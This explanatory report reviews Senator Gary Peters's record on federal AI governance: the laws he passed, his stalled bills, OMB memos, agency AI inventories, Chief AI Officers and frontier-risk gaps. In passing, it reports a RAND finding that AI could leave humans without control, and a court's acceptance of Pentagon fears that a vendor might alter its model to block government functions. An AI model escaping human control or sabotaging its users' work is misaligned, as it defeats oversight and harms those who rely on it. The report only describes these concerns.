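# Gary Peters's legacy in US federal AI governance

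## What did Peters put into law, and what did he only propose?

Gary Peters is a Democratic senator from Michigan who leaves the Senate in January 2027. He chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC) from 2021 to January 2025 and has been its senior Democrat since. As chairman, he was the lead sponsor of two laws on how federal agencies buy and use artificial intelligence, the AI Training Act and the Advancing American AI Act, both enacted in late 2022. He had earlier co-sponsored a third, the AI in Government Act of 2020. He also wrote four AI bills that the committee approved in 2023 and 2024 but the full Senate never voted on.

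The committee's remit largely explains why Peters's AI legislation was mostly about the government's own AI. *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), HSGAC's report on its work in 2023 and 2024, lists the twelve subjects that Senate rules assign to it. They include the civil service, government information, the organization of the executive branch, the census, the Postal Service and the local affairs of Washington, D.C. None of the twelve covers the products of private AI companies. HSGAC can still investigate companies, and in 2024 Peters published a staff report on how hedge funds use AI in trading.

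Such laws tend to work through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos tell agencies how to carry out laws and presidential orders. A president can withdraw an executive order, and OMB can replace a memo, without asking Congress. A statute binds both until Congress repeals it or a sunset clause ends the legal duty on a set date. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Peters led two of the five laws and co-sponsored a third.

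### The two laws he led

The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022), or AI Training Act, became law on 17 October 2022. It requires OMB to provide an AI course for the people who buy and manage technology for the government, namely employees in contracting, program management, logistics, cost estimating, and the research, engineering and testing of systems. Agency heads can add other staff. The course must explain how AI works, what it could do for the government, what its risks are (including discrimination and threats to privacy), how to reduce those risks, and where the technology is heading.

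OMB had a year to start the program and must offer it at least annually after that, updating the content at least every two years. It must also have a way to measure participation and collect feedback. The act doesn't require contracting officers to take the course or bar untrained ones from buying AI, so its effect depends heavily on how many people take the training. It doesn't cover the Defense Department or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The act expires after ten years, on 17 October 2032.

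The Advancing American AI Act is broader and shorter-lived. It became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which ran to 4,408 pages according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. The full text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), opens with the aim of encouraging AI programs that make the country more competitive. Several provisions are meant to speed up adoption. For instance, OMB had to pick four new uses of AI that combine scattered government data, and had to start pilots within a year. The act also raised the limit on one fast-track method of buying innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million.

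Section 7225 directs OMB to require each agency to keep a list of its AI use cases, meaning the particular jobs for which it uses AI or plans to. The agency must share the list with other agencies and publish it in a form OMB chooses, as far as law and policy allow, which leaves room to withhold sensitive law-enforcement and national-security uses. The act also encourages but does not require OMB to arrange a single public directory of all the lists.

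Section 7224 gave OMB a year to develop a "means" of ensuring that AI contracts follow OMB's own AI guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns the data a contractor handles, and address how to secure training data and algorithms against tampering. The act does not specify the means, but a memo or a standard contract clause would seem to qualify. OMB must update whatever it develops at least every two years and brief Congress on it. The same section gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to issue its own policies on acquiring and using AI.

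The act exempts the Defense Department only from the inventory section, but it exempts intelligence agencies entirely. Its contract provisions apply to an "artificial intelligence system", a term whose definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. That exclusion is less obviously harmless than it may have seemed in 2022, because ordinary office software now comes with a chatbot.

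Most of these provisions expire soon. The contract provisions and the pilot program end five years after enactment, on 23 December 2027. The inventory provision instead requires OMB to act within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". If the five years run from the 60-day deadline of 21 February 2023, the duty ends on 21 February 2028. If OMB acted before the deadline, or if the five years run from enactment, it ends up to two months earlier. In each case, the duty lapses about a year after Peters leaves the Senate.

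Congress does not appear to have extended it. An unofficial June 2026 copy of the codified provision, U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), still has the original five-year period.

### The four bills that stalled

Peters held three hearings on AI in 2023, one each on its risks and opportunities, its use in government, and how the government buys it. The bills he introduced in 2023 and 2024 would have gone well beyond training and inventories.

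The simplest was the AI Leadership Training Act, which would have extended the idea of the 2022 training law from purchasing staff to managers. According to HSGAC's *Committee Passes Peters and Braun Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Artificial Intelligence Training*, it would have required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to train supervisors and managers in AI's capabilities, risks and ethical implications, so that they could judge whether a given tool suited their agency's work.

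The Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act would have directed OMB to issue guidance on how agencies treat people affected by automated systems. According to *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency of Federal Government's Use*, from the Office of Senator Gary Peters, agencies would notify people who were interacting with certain automated systems and anyone about whom they had made a critical decision with a system's help. If the decision went against that person, the agency would offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Peters's office cited a study that found an automated system at the Internal Revenue Service was more likely to recommend Black taxpayers than white taxpayers for audit.

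The committee weakened the bill slightly by changing OMB's consultation with other agencies from a requirement to a suggestion. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored a House version with the same text, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024).

The AI LEAD Act (Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment) would have created a Chief AI Officer at every agency to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. Each agency would also have needed an AI strategy and a board of senior officials. A council of these officers would have coordinated practice across the government. OMB would have had three months to set up the council, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note on the bill, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Advances Bill to Oversee Agencies' Promotion of AI* (2023).

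The PREPARED for AI Act, the most ambitious of the four, would have made agencies assess risk before buying AI. According to HSGAC's report on the *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an agency would first have classified each intended use of AI by risk. For a high-risk use, one that could affect people's rights or safety, it would have had to carry out an impact assessment, obtain documentation from the supplier on data sources and known limitations, test the system before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Systems already in use would have had 270 days to comply. The bill would have banned three uses: reading emotions from faces, acting against people on the basis of biometric categories (with an exception for estimating age in child abuse investigations), and social scoring. It would also have allowed waivers and exceptions to the risk requirements and created two pilot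 programs for faster purchasing.

The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* contained far more specific contract terms than the 2022 law. It would have barred an agency from acquiring AI for a high-risk use until the contract included them. The supplier would have had to disclose the system's intended purpose and potential risks. It would also have had to report any "adverse outcome" to the agency, which ranged from a death to the wrongful denial of a benefit, and explain the cause. The agency would have kept its rights over government data, including protection against the supplier using that data to improve its commercial products without authorization.

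The bill's provisions went further than the evidence the committee gave for them. The committee's report gives three examples of harm: an addiction-risk model that led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers, a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of color, and a translation tool that contributed to the wrongful denial of asylum to an Afghan refugee. Only the last example involved a federal body's own use of AI.

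All four bills stopped after a committee reported them to the Senate. Reported bills go onto the Senate calendar, the list of measures that the full chamber can take up, and most stay there until they die at the end of the two-year Congress. In govinfo, an official index, the entries for the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act* and the *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act* end with the committee's reports to the Senate. ProPublica's tracker page for the *TAG Act* (2023) and FastDemocracy's for the *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) end with placement on the calendar.

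| Bill | Republican co-sponsors | Introduced | Committee vote | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Training Act | Mike Braun | 11 May 2023 | Approved; no tally in HSGAC's announcement | Reported to Senate, 2 November 2023 |
| TAG Act | Mike Braun, James Lankford | 7 June 2023 | 10–1 | Senate calendar, 22 August 2023 |
| AI LEAD Act | John Cornyn | 13 July 2023 | 10–2 | Senate calendar, 10 September 2024 |
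| PREPARED for AI Act | Thom Tillis | 11 June 2024 | 8–3 | Senate calendar, 16 December 2024 |

Democrats controlled the Senate throughout, so a hostile majority does not explain the lack of a floor vote. The committee tallies do show Republican support declining. MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication, reported votes of 10–1 on the TAG Act in June 2023 and 10–2 on the AI LEAD Act that July. Peters's side had eight seats on the committee, so at least two Republicans must have voted for each bill.

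A year later, the PREPARED for AI Act got no Republican votes in committee, even though Peters had narrowed it before the vote to focus on high-risk uses and added provisions for small businesses. Tillis, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, did not sit on the committee. The three Republicans present voted no, and the other four registered their opposition by proxy. The three included Lankford, who had co-sponsored the TAG Act, and Rand Paul, who became the committee's chairman in January 2025.

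Peters does not appear to have reintroduced any of the four bills since. The "AI LEAD Act" of September 2025 is an unrelated bill by Senator Dick Durbin that went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *AI LEAD Act*, 2025). But one subtitle of an April 2026 House bill reuses the name and outline of Peters's original act (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026).

### How much of the credit is his?

Peters's claim to credit is strongest for the AI Training Act. *Peters Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from his office, describes him as the bill's author, and his own committee reported it to the Senate. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, had already raised the need to train federal workers, according to the same press release.

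That press release also takes credit for "a Peters provision" in an earlier government funding law, which is a stretch. The provision is almost certainly the AI in Government Act of 2020, because its description matches almost word for word the one in Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, first introduced that bill in 2018 with two Republicans, Cory Gardner and Rob Portman. Peters joined as an original co-sponsor when Schatz reintroduced it in May 2019, and he is listed last of five in Bill Sponsor's *S. 1363* (2020). By the time the bill passed, he was the senior Democrat on HSGAC, which handled it, and that may have helped, but there is no evidence that he wrote it.

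The 2020 act still matters to his record because his later work builds on it. It set up a center of AI expertise in the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. It also required OMB to issue a memo on AI governance and agencies to respond with their own plans. The Advancing American AI Act requires contracts to follow the guidance that the 2020 act ordered.

President Trump, not Peters, created the inventories in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government. The Advancing American AI Act cites that order by number. HSGAC's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill* says Peters led the 2022 act, which turned a president's instruction into a legal duty that a later president could not cancel alone. That is worth something, though perhaps less than it sounds. GAO still included the 2020 order among the sources of agencies' AI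 duties in 2025, so the inventories would have had a legal footing without the statute. The statute, unlike the order, also has an expiry date.

Peters proposed Chief AI Officers before the White House required them. He introduced the AI LEAD Act on 13 July 2023, and that October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required agencies to appoint such officers. Only the timing and the resemblance suggest that the bill shaped the order. HSGAC's activities report credits Peters by name almost throughout, but its passage on the AI LEAD Act does not say the bill influenced the order. White House staff may have borrowed from the bill, or both texts may have drawn on ideas already in circulation. The bill never passed, and the officers exist because of executive orders and OMB memos, not a law by Peters.

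## What survived the change from Biden to Trump, and how well does it work?

Inventories, Chief AI Officers and AI training all outlasted the Biden administration. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but when OMB replaced Biden's memos on government AI that April, it kept most of what they had set up. It also gave agencies another year to put risk controls in place, dropped some protections against discrimination, and put more emphasis on adopting AI. The inventories have grown quickly since then, but most entries for the riskiest systems in operation are incomplete. At several large agencies, it is hard to tell from public sources who the Chief AI Officer is.

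### What OMB kept and what it changed

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued by Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), required agencies to name a Chief AI Officer, list their AI uses at least once a year, and apply minimum safeguards to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, keeps all three requirements. It also keeps the council through which the officers coordinate, though the council ends after five years unless OMB's director extends it.

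The core safeguards are much the same in both memos. An agency must test a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, have it reviewed by someone who did not build it, monitor it in use, and train the people who operate it. An agency that cannot do this must stop using the system, unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier uses | Two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, high-impact |
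| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Checking for worse performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting uses | Not among the minimum practices |
| Notice to people whom the AI is likely to affect | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Ruling that a use on the default list is not risky | Chief AI Officer only, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the officer; OMB sees it on request |
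| Small, time-limited pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them |

Peters's stalled TAG Act would have required notice and an appeal to a human reviewer. M-25-21 has no general notice requirement, and it provides for human review and appeal only "when appropriate". It calls for agencies to describe potential effects on civil rights and any steps they plan to take. M-24-10 had required them to measure disparities and to stop using a system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

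The default list of risky uses also changed slightly. It still includes medical devices and biometric identification, but according to FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, it no longer mentions election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent.

OMB replaced Biden's memo on buying AI on the same day. The new memo, M-25-22, builds on the contract provisions of Peters's Advancing American AI Act. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), M-25-22 bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, which is close to a term in Peters's PREPARED for AI Act. It also urges agencies to buy American AI. A memo binds agencies rather than contractors, so these terms take effect only once they are in a contract or a purchasing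 regulation.

Brookings found the continuity between the Biden and Trump memos more striking than the change. That seems right for the offices and procedures, but less so for the protections for individuals.

### Inventories

Both Trump's 2020 executive order and Peters's 2022 act require inventories, although the act's requirement expires in early 2028. Early compliance was poor. In 2022, Stanford researchers called the government's implementation of its main AI orders and the AI in Government Act "weak and inconsistent", as Wang, Suzgun and colleagues recount in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025).

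Reporting has improved a lot since 2023, when 21 agencies listed 710 AI uses. In 2025, 41 agencies listed about 3,600, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings study by Valerie Wirtschafter. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* bases its 70% figure on the revised 2024 total of 2,133. The increase is about 105% if measured from the first published 2024 total of 1,757. The 70% figure is better because the first total left out uses that the revised one includes.

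Even 70% overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had reported its research projects more fully and that actual use had not changed much. Excluding NASA from both years reduces the growth to about 50%. Some of the remaining growth probably also reflects better reporting. Wirtschafter said the overall rise was probably due to both new uses and better disclosure, as well as to NASA.

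Agencies also differ in what they count as a "use case." Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages such as R as uses of AI, and some listed one tool several times for different offices. The lists leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and they do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group. In April 2025, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, worried that DOGE might not follow the new rules at all.

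The inventories reveal things that would otherwise be hard to find out. For example, a branch of the Department of Health and Human Services reported two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programs. But following a system from one year to the next is difficult because many entries have no permanent identifier, partly because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* allows agencies to delete the identifier column from the version they publish.

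### The riskiest uses

Peters's act requires a list of uses. The questions about risk come from OMB's memos and instructions, and agencies answer them much less reliably.

Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, or 12% of the total. In 2024 they had labelled 351 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, or 16%. Part of the drop is due to NASA, which added hundreds of research projects but has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name, and found that 85% of those with a risk label in 2024 kept one in 2025. It found that 32 uses lost their label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Eight others gained one.

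In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies often gave the same reason for another 110 uses that were on the default list but that they ruled were not high-impact. Wirtschafter told FedScoop the test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden policies, thought it confused some officials and gave others a loophole. AI often informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to say whether its output was the principal basis. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

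Trump's M-25-21 kept a test from Biden's M-24-10, which also told agencies to consider whether an output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings contrasts Trump's wording with a broader Biden-era phrase, AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but the narrower phrase appears in both memos. Its wording, "a" principal basis, leaves room for more than one. M-25-21 adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a human reviewer should not be enough to keep a system out of that category.

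Agencies apply the test for high-impact AI inconsistently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

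The deadline for safeguards passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, some adding detail and some removing high-impact labels. Removing a label may reflect an honest reassessment, but it also frees the agency from the requirement to apply the safeguards or switch the system off.

More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings, which counted answers such as "in process" as missing. The safeguards themselves may have existed, and the public inventories were due in January, before the deadline. Still, outsiders cannot use the inventories to check whether agencies are complying. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, published less about its risk management in 2025 than in 2024.

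### Chief AI Officers

Trump revoked the order that created these officers, so they now rest on M-25-21, which cites two of Trump's own orders as its authority.

Under the memo, the officer's job is to "champion" the agency's AI goals, and promoting adoption is the first duty listed. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes a move from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance", in which agencies judge officers mainly by whether they get systems into use. This is a change of emphasis, since M-24-10 had already made officers responsible for advocating AI's benefits. The paper also compares the backgrounds of council members under each president, but that evidence is weak because it covers only nine Trump-era members, one of whom, Jonathan Mayer, had left the Justice Department post by early 2025.

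Most officers have had another job from the start. Wang and colleagues looked for officers at 266 agencies in October 2024 and found 80, including one at nearly every large agency. Of the 80, 89% already held another significant post, often chief information officer or chief data officer. Agencies that asked Congress for AI funding requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer's operations, excluding the Defense Department's far larger request. Combining the jobs may suit a small agency that uses little AI, but at a large one it may leave the officer too little time to review risky systems.

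Turnover has since added to the problem. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, covers 25 agencies. Seven have acting officers, and the entries for another six read "Unknown". At least nine of the 18 people listed hold another technology or data post.

Veterans Affairs has an acting Chief AI Officer, and GovCIO Media could not identify one at Justice, Homeland Security or Energy. These gaps matter because the four departments report the most high-impact uses of AI. The three posts are not necessarily vacant, though. Homeland Security has a new acting chief information officer who may have taken on the AI role as well, and Energy has a deputy Chief AI Officer. Officers are also harder to look up now because the government's AI.gov site no longer carries its directory of them.

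Some of the titles have changed too. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, and the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Health and Human Services, NASA, the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission now have officers titled "chief super intelligence officer" or a close variant. The order also calls for a proposal to Congress on a new legal definition, which might change what agencies have to report.

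### Training

Peters's AI Training Act requires OMB to keep offering training to purchasing staff until 2032, regardless of its memos. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to use the annual training it provides with the General Services Administration, but the memo's section on training sets no attendance target. OMB separately requires agencies to train the people who operate high-impact systems.

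There is a good case for training buyers in particular. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, which means that much of the government's control over its AI depends on the people who write and manage contracts. Agencies are not filling the gap in AI skills through hiring. They posted 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026.

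Brookings considered the General Services Administration's courses valuable but found that staff had limited incentives to take them, given the other demands on their time. It recommended rewarding AI training in annual performance reviews. OMB must collect participation figures and feedback, but these would not show whether the courses lead to better purchasing. A more useful test would compare contracts written by trained and untrained officers, for example on whether they protect government data as M-25-22 requires.

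### Did putting things in statute help them survive?

The main evidence against this is that OMB kept the officers, even though they had no statute behind them and had lost their executive order. It also kept the minimum safeguards, which existed only in a memo. The inventories rested on both a statute and Trump's own 2020 order, so their survival does not show which of the two mattered. A simpler explanation is that the new administration kept what Trump had started in his first term or what it found useful. Officers and a council, for example, can speed up AI adoption as well as restrain it.

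Statute did affect the details. OMB wanted to spare agencies from reporting every everyday use of commercial AI, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents. Its 2025 guidance lets them report 20 such uses collectively, but cites "statutory obligations" as the reason they cannot omit them entirely. The statutes also extended the system to independent regulatory agencies. Neither the 2020 order nor Biden's order covered these agencies, but M-24-10 did, because the AI in Government Act and Peters's 2022 act define "agency" more broadly, and M-25-21 covers them too.

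A statute does not guarantee that anyone acts on it, however. The AI in Government Act told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, which took OMB more than three years to produce as M-24-10. Compliance rose sharply once the White House pushed for it. Wang and colleagues found that 86% of large agencies published the plans that M-24-10 required or declared that they did not use AI, whereas only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order had published the plans it required. The gap is too large for differences between the two groups of agencies to explain much of it.

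The best argument for putting safeguards in statute is that OMB removed the notice requirement and the checks for demographic disparities without a vote in Congress. Both existed only in Biden's memo. OMB could not have dropped the notice requirement so easily if the TAG Act had passed. Peters's inventory law similarly protects against a president who wants to stop publishing the lists, but Trump has not tried to do so.

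## Did the focus on government use miss the larger risks of AI?

The focus on government use did mostly miss the larger risks of AI. None of Peters's AI laws requires a company to test a dangerous model, report an accident or stop development. They do very little about frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models through misuse or loss of control. Peters knew about that risk and co-sponsored a 2022 law on catastrophes that covers it, but the law only calls for studies and emergency plans. His main argument for starting with the government was that its rules and purchasing power would change how companies build AI for everyone. There is little sign of that so far, and the Trump administration has used the same purchasing power for its own purposes.

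### The case against his approach

Suppose a company builds a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Peters's laws don't affect the model unless the company sells it to a federal agency. If it does, the agency has to list what it uses the model for, and its purchasing staff may have taken a course on AI risks. Even under the stalled PREPARED for AI Act, an agency that wanted the model to summarize meetings would probably have rated that use low-risk, whatever else the model could do.

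No prominent critic appears to have said that Peters, by name, missed the larger risks of AI by focusing on government use. Advocates of stricter rules have talked about Congress in general. For example, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". That implies that none of Peters's bills had done so, although the statement was written to praise the new bill and does not assess his record. The bill, led by Senator Mitt Romney, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to guard against AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

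A later bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal shows more clearly what Peters's laws lack. It would require developers whose systems crossed a set threshold of computing power to join an evaluation program at the Energy Department before release, and it would impose steep daily fines on violators. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this with the "patchwork of voluntary commitments and agency guidance" that the US has relied on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, assessed the bill favorably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), partly because it would help the government keep track of a fast-changing field.

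### What Peters said for it

Peters saw rules for agencies as a trial run. He told Politico in July 2023 that testing ideas in government could provide "a model for what we want to do broadly in the commercial side," according to a profile excerpted in HSGAC's *ICYMI* (2023). He also thought senators needed to get comfortable with the subject before Congress could go "broader and bigger".

His second argument was that federal purchasing could shape the AI market. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor who advised the White House on AI, told Politico that the government would be among the largest buyers of AI, so its standards would have a pronounced effect on the industry. When Peters opened a hearing that September, he said that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, and that the industry had no standard way to evaluate AI for risk (HSGAC, *Governing AI Through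 Acquisition and Procurement*, 2024). Federal purchasing policy could help create one.

There is also a good case that government use is itself a serious risk. In March 2023 Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Peters's committee about an automated system in Michigan, his home state. It wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt. At the September hearing, Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, warned that officials would use AI to find and suppress speech much more efficiently.

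Peters's defenders can also point to jurisdiction. The main bills on standards for commercial AI went to the Commerce Committee, not to HSGAC. In the Congressional Record (2023), John Thune presented one of them, his bill with Amy Klobuchar, as a lighter alternative to Biden's executive order, with only transparency reporting for "high-impact" applications.

A senator can introduce a bill on any subject, so jurisdiction limited what Peters's committee could approve but not what he could propose. Four members of his committee sponsored or cosponsored the two frontier AI bills, Romney and Maggie Hassan the first, and Hawley and Blumenthal the second.

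Bills on government operations were the ones that could pass in 2022, but by 2024 purchasing no longer looked like an easier subject than frontier models. Romney and Hawley were willing to regulate frontier models, yet both were among the seven Republicans who opposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which contained Peters's purchasing rules, in committee that year. Peters might still have achieved nothing by switching, because neither frontier bill appears to have become law either.

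### Has federal purchasing changed what companies build?

There is no clear public example of a company changing an AI product because of terms that came from Peters's laws. That is weak evidence against his theory, which has hardly been tested. His 2022 act left the terms to OMB, whose memos do not bind vendors directly. Politico Pro's *Peters unveils sweeping bill on government use of AI* suggested that the PREPARED for AI Act could shape how the wider industry handled risk, but the bill never took effect.

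The Trump administration has used purchasing more aggressively. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to use only "unbiased AI". A December OMB directive gave them until early March 2026 to make sure their AI was "truthful" and did not favor "ideological dogmas", MeriTalk reported. It is not clear whether any company changed a model to comply. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has since proposed writing similar conditions into law.

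The dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a much better test of how far a federal buyer can push a vendor. The company had already loosened its terms for national security customers, according to a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But its contracts still prohibited customers from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or to put Americans under mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

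On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and USAi.gov, its AI platform for agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and Health and Human Services also confirmed they would comply, as Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reported.

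The courts have only partly limited this. On 26 March a federal court in California paused Trump's directive, and GSA (2026) announced it was restoring Anthropic's earlier status. In August the same court found that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that one 2–1. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. CCIA, an industry association,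 objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors with less certainty.

Peters was right that a federal buyer can put heavy pressure on an AI company. But in this case the government was pushing for fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave up the business rather than drop its last two prohibitions. A company that cared as much about avoiding safety tests might also give up federal business.

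Peters's 2022 act gave little protection against this use of purchasing power, because it ties contracts to guidance from OMB, which works for the president. The PREPARED for AI Act would have written some contract terms into law, but it might not have stopped an administration from adding its own.

### Did Peters ignore catastrophic risk?

Peters addressed the larger risks of AI, but gave them much less attention than bias, transparency and the quality of government services. His main contribution on these risks was the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which he sponsored with Rob Portman, then the senior Republican on HSGAC. When the committee approved the bill, HSGAC's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* listed "AI systems gone awry" among the events the government was not ready for. The specific warning about AI in that announcement came from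 Portman, while Peters's statement was about planning for unlikely threats in general.

The act became law in December 2022, in the same defense bill as the Advancing American AI Act. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must together assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. Their report must estimate, where feasible, how likely the worst threats are and how much harm they could do. It must also forecast whether the overall risk will change significantly within ten years, and recommend legislation where appropriate.

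The secretary must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, and on "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That wording covers both misuse of AI and loss of control over it, without naming AI.

The act also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and a national exercise to test it. The strategy must assume that power, water and communications have failed. But the act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. If an assessment found that a model was about to cause a disaster, the act would not authorize the secretary to intervene.

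The think tank RAND carried out the first assessment for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found that AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilize governments and economies, and potentially leave humans without control over their own future. They called the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and said there was little evidence or rigorous modeling. Their options for reducing the risk ranged from human oversight of high-risk decisions to pausing AI development until safety protocols were in place. They listed no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

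According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the report came out in late October 2024, about ten months after the act's deadline. The next is not due until December 2033. A ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI, though it may suit supervolcanoes.

Peters's 2023 hearings show a similar pattern. His witnesses in March included Jason Matheny, RAND's president, who warned that AI could help people create new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. According to the hearing transcript, Matheny asked the government to consider a regulatory framework for AI, requirements to track the most powerful computing hardware, and safety and security requirements in federal purchases. Peters later took up only the purchasing idea in a bill of his own. In his first round of questions that day, Peters asked the other two witnesses about opaque algorithms, bias and responsible design, while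 Hassan asked Matheny about cyberattacks.

A fourth hearing, in November 2023, covered the philosophy of AI. Peters said in his opening statement that "piecemeal policy alone" would not be enough and spoke of risks to democracy, civil liberties and "even our human agency". But he had invited an economist, a constitutional lawyer and a philosopher who were skeptical of the industry's talk of superhuman machines. The economist, Daron Acemoglu, called the emphasis on general intelligence a chimera and a distraction from more useful technology.

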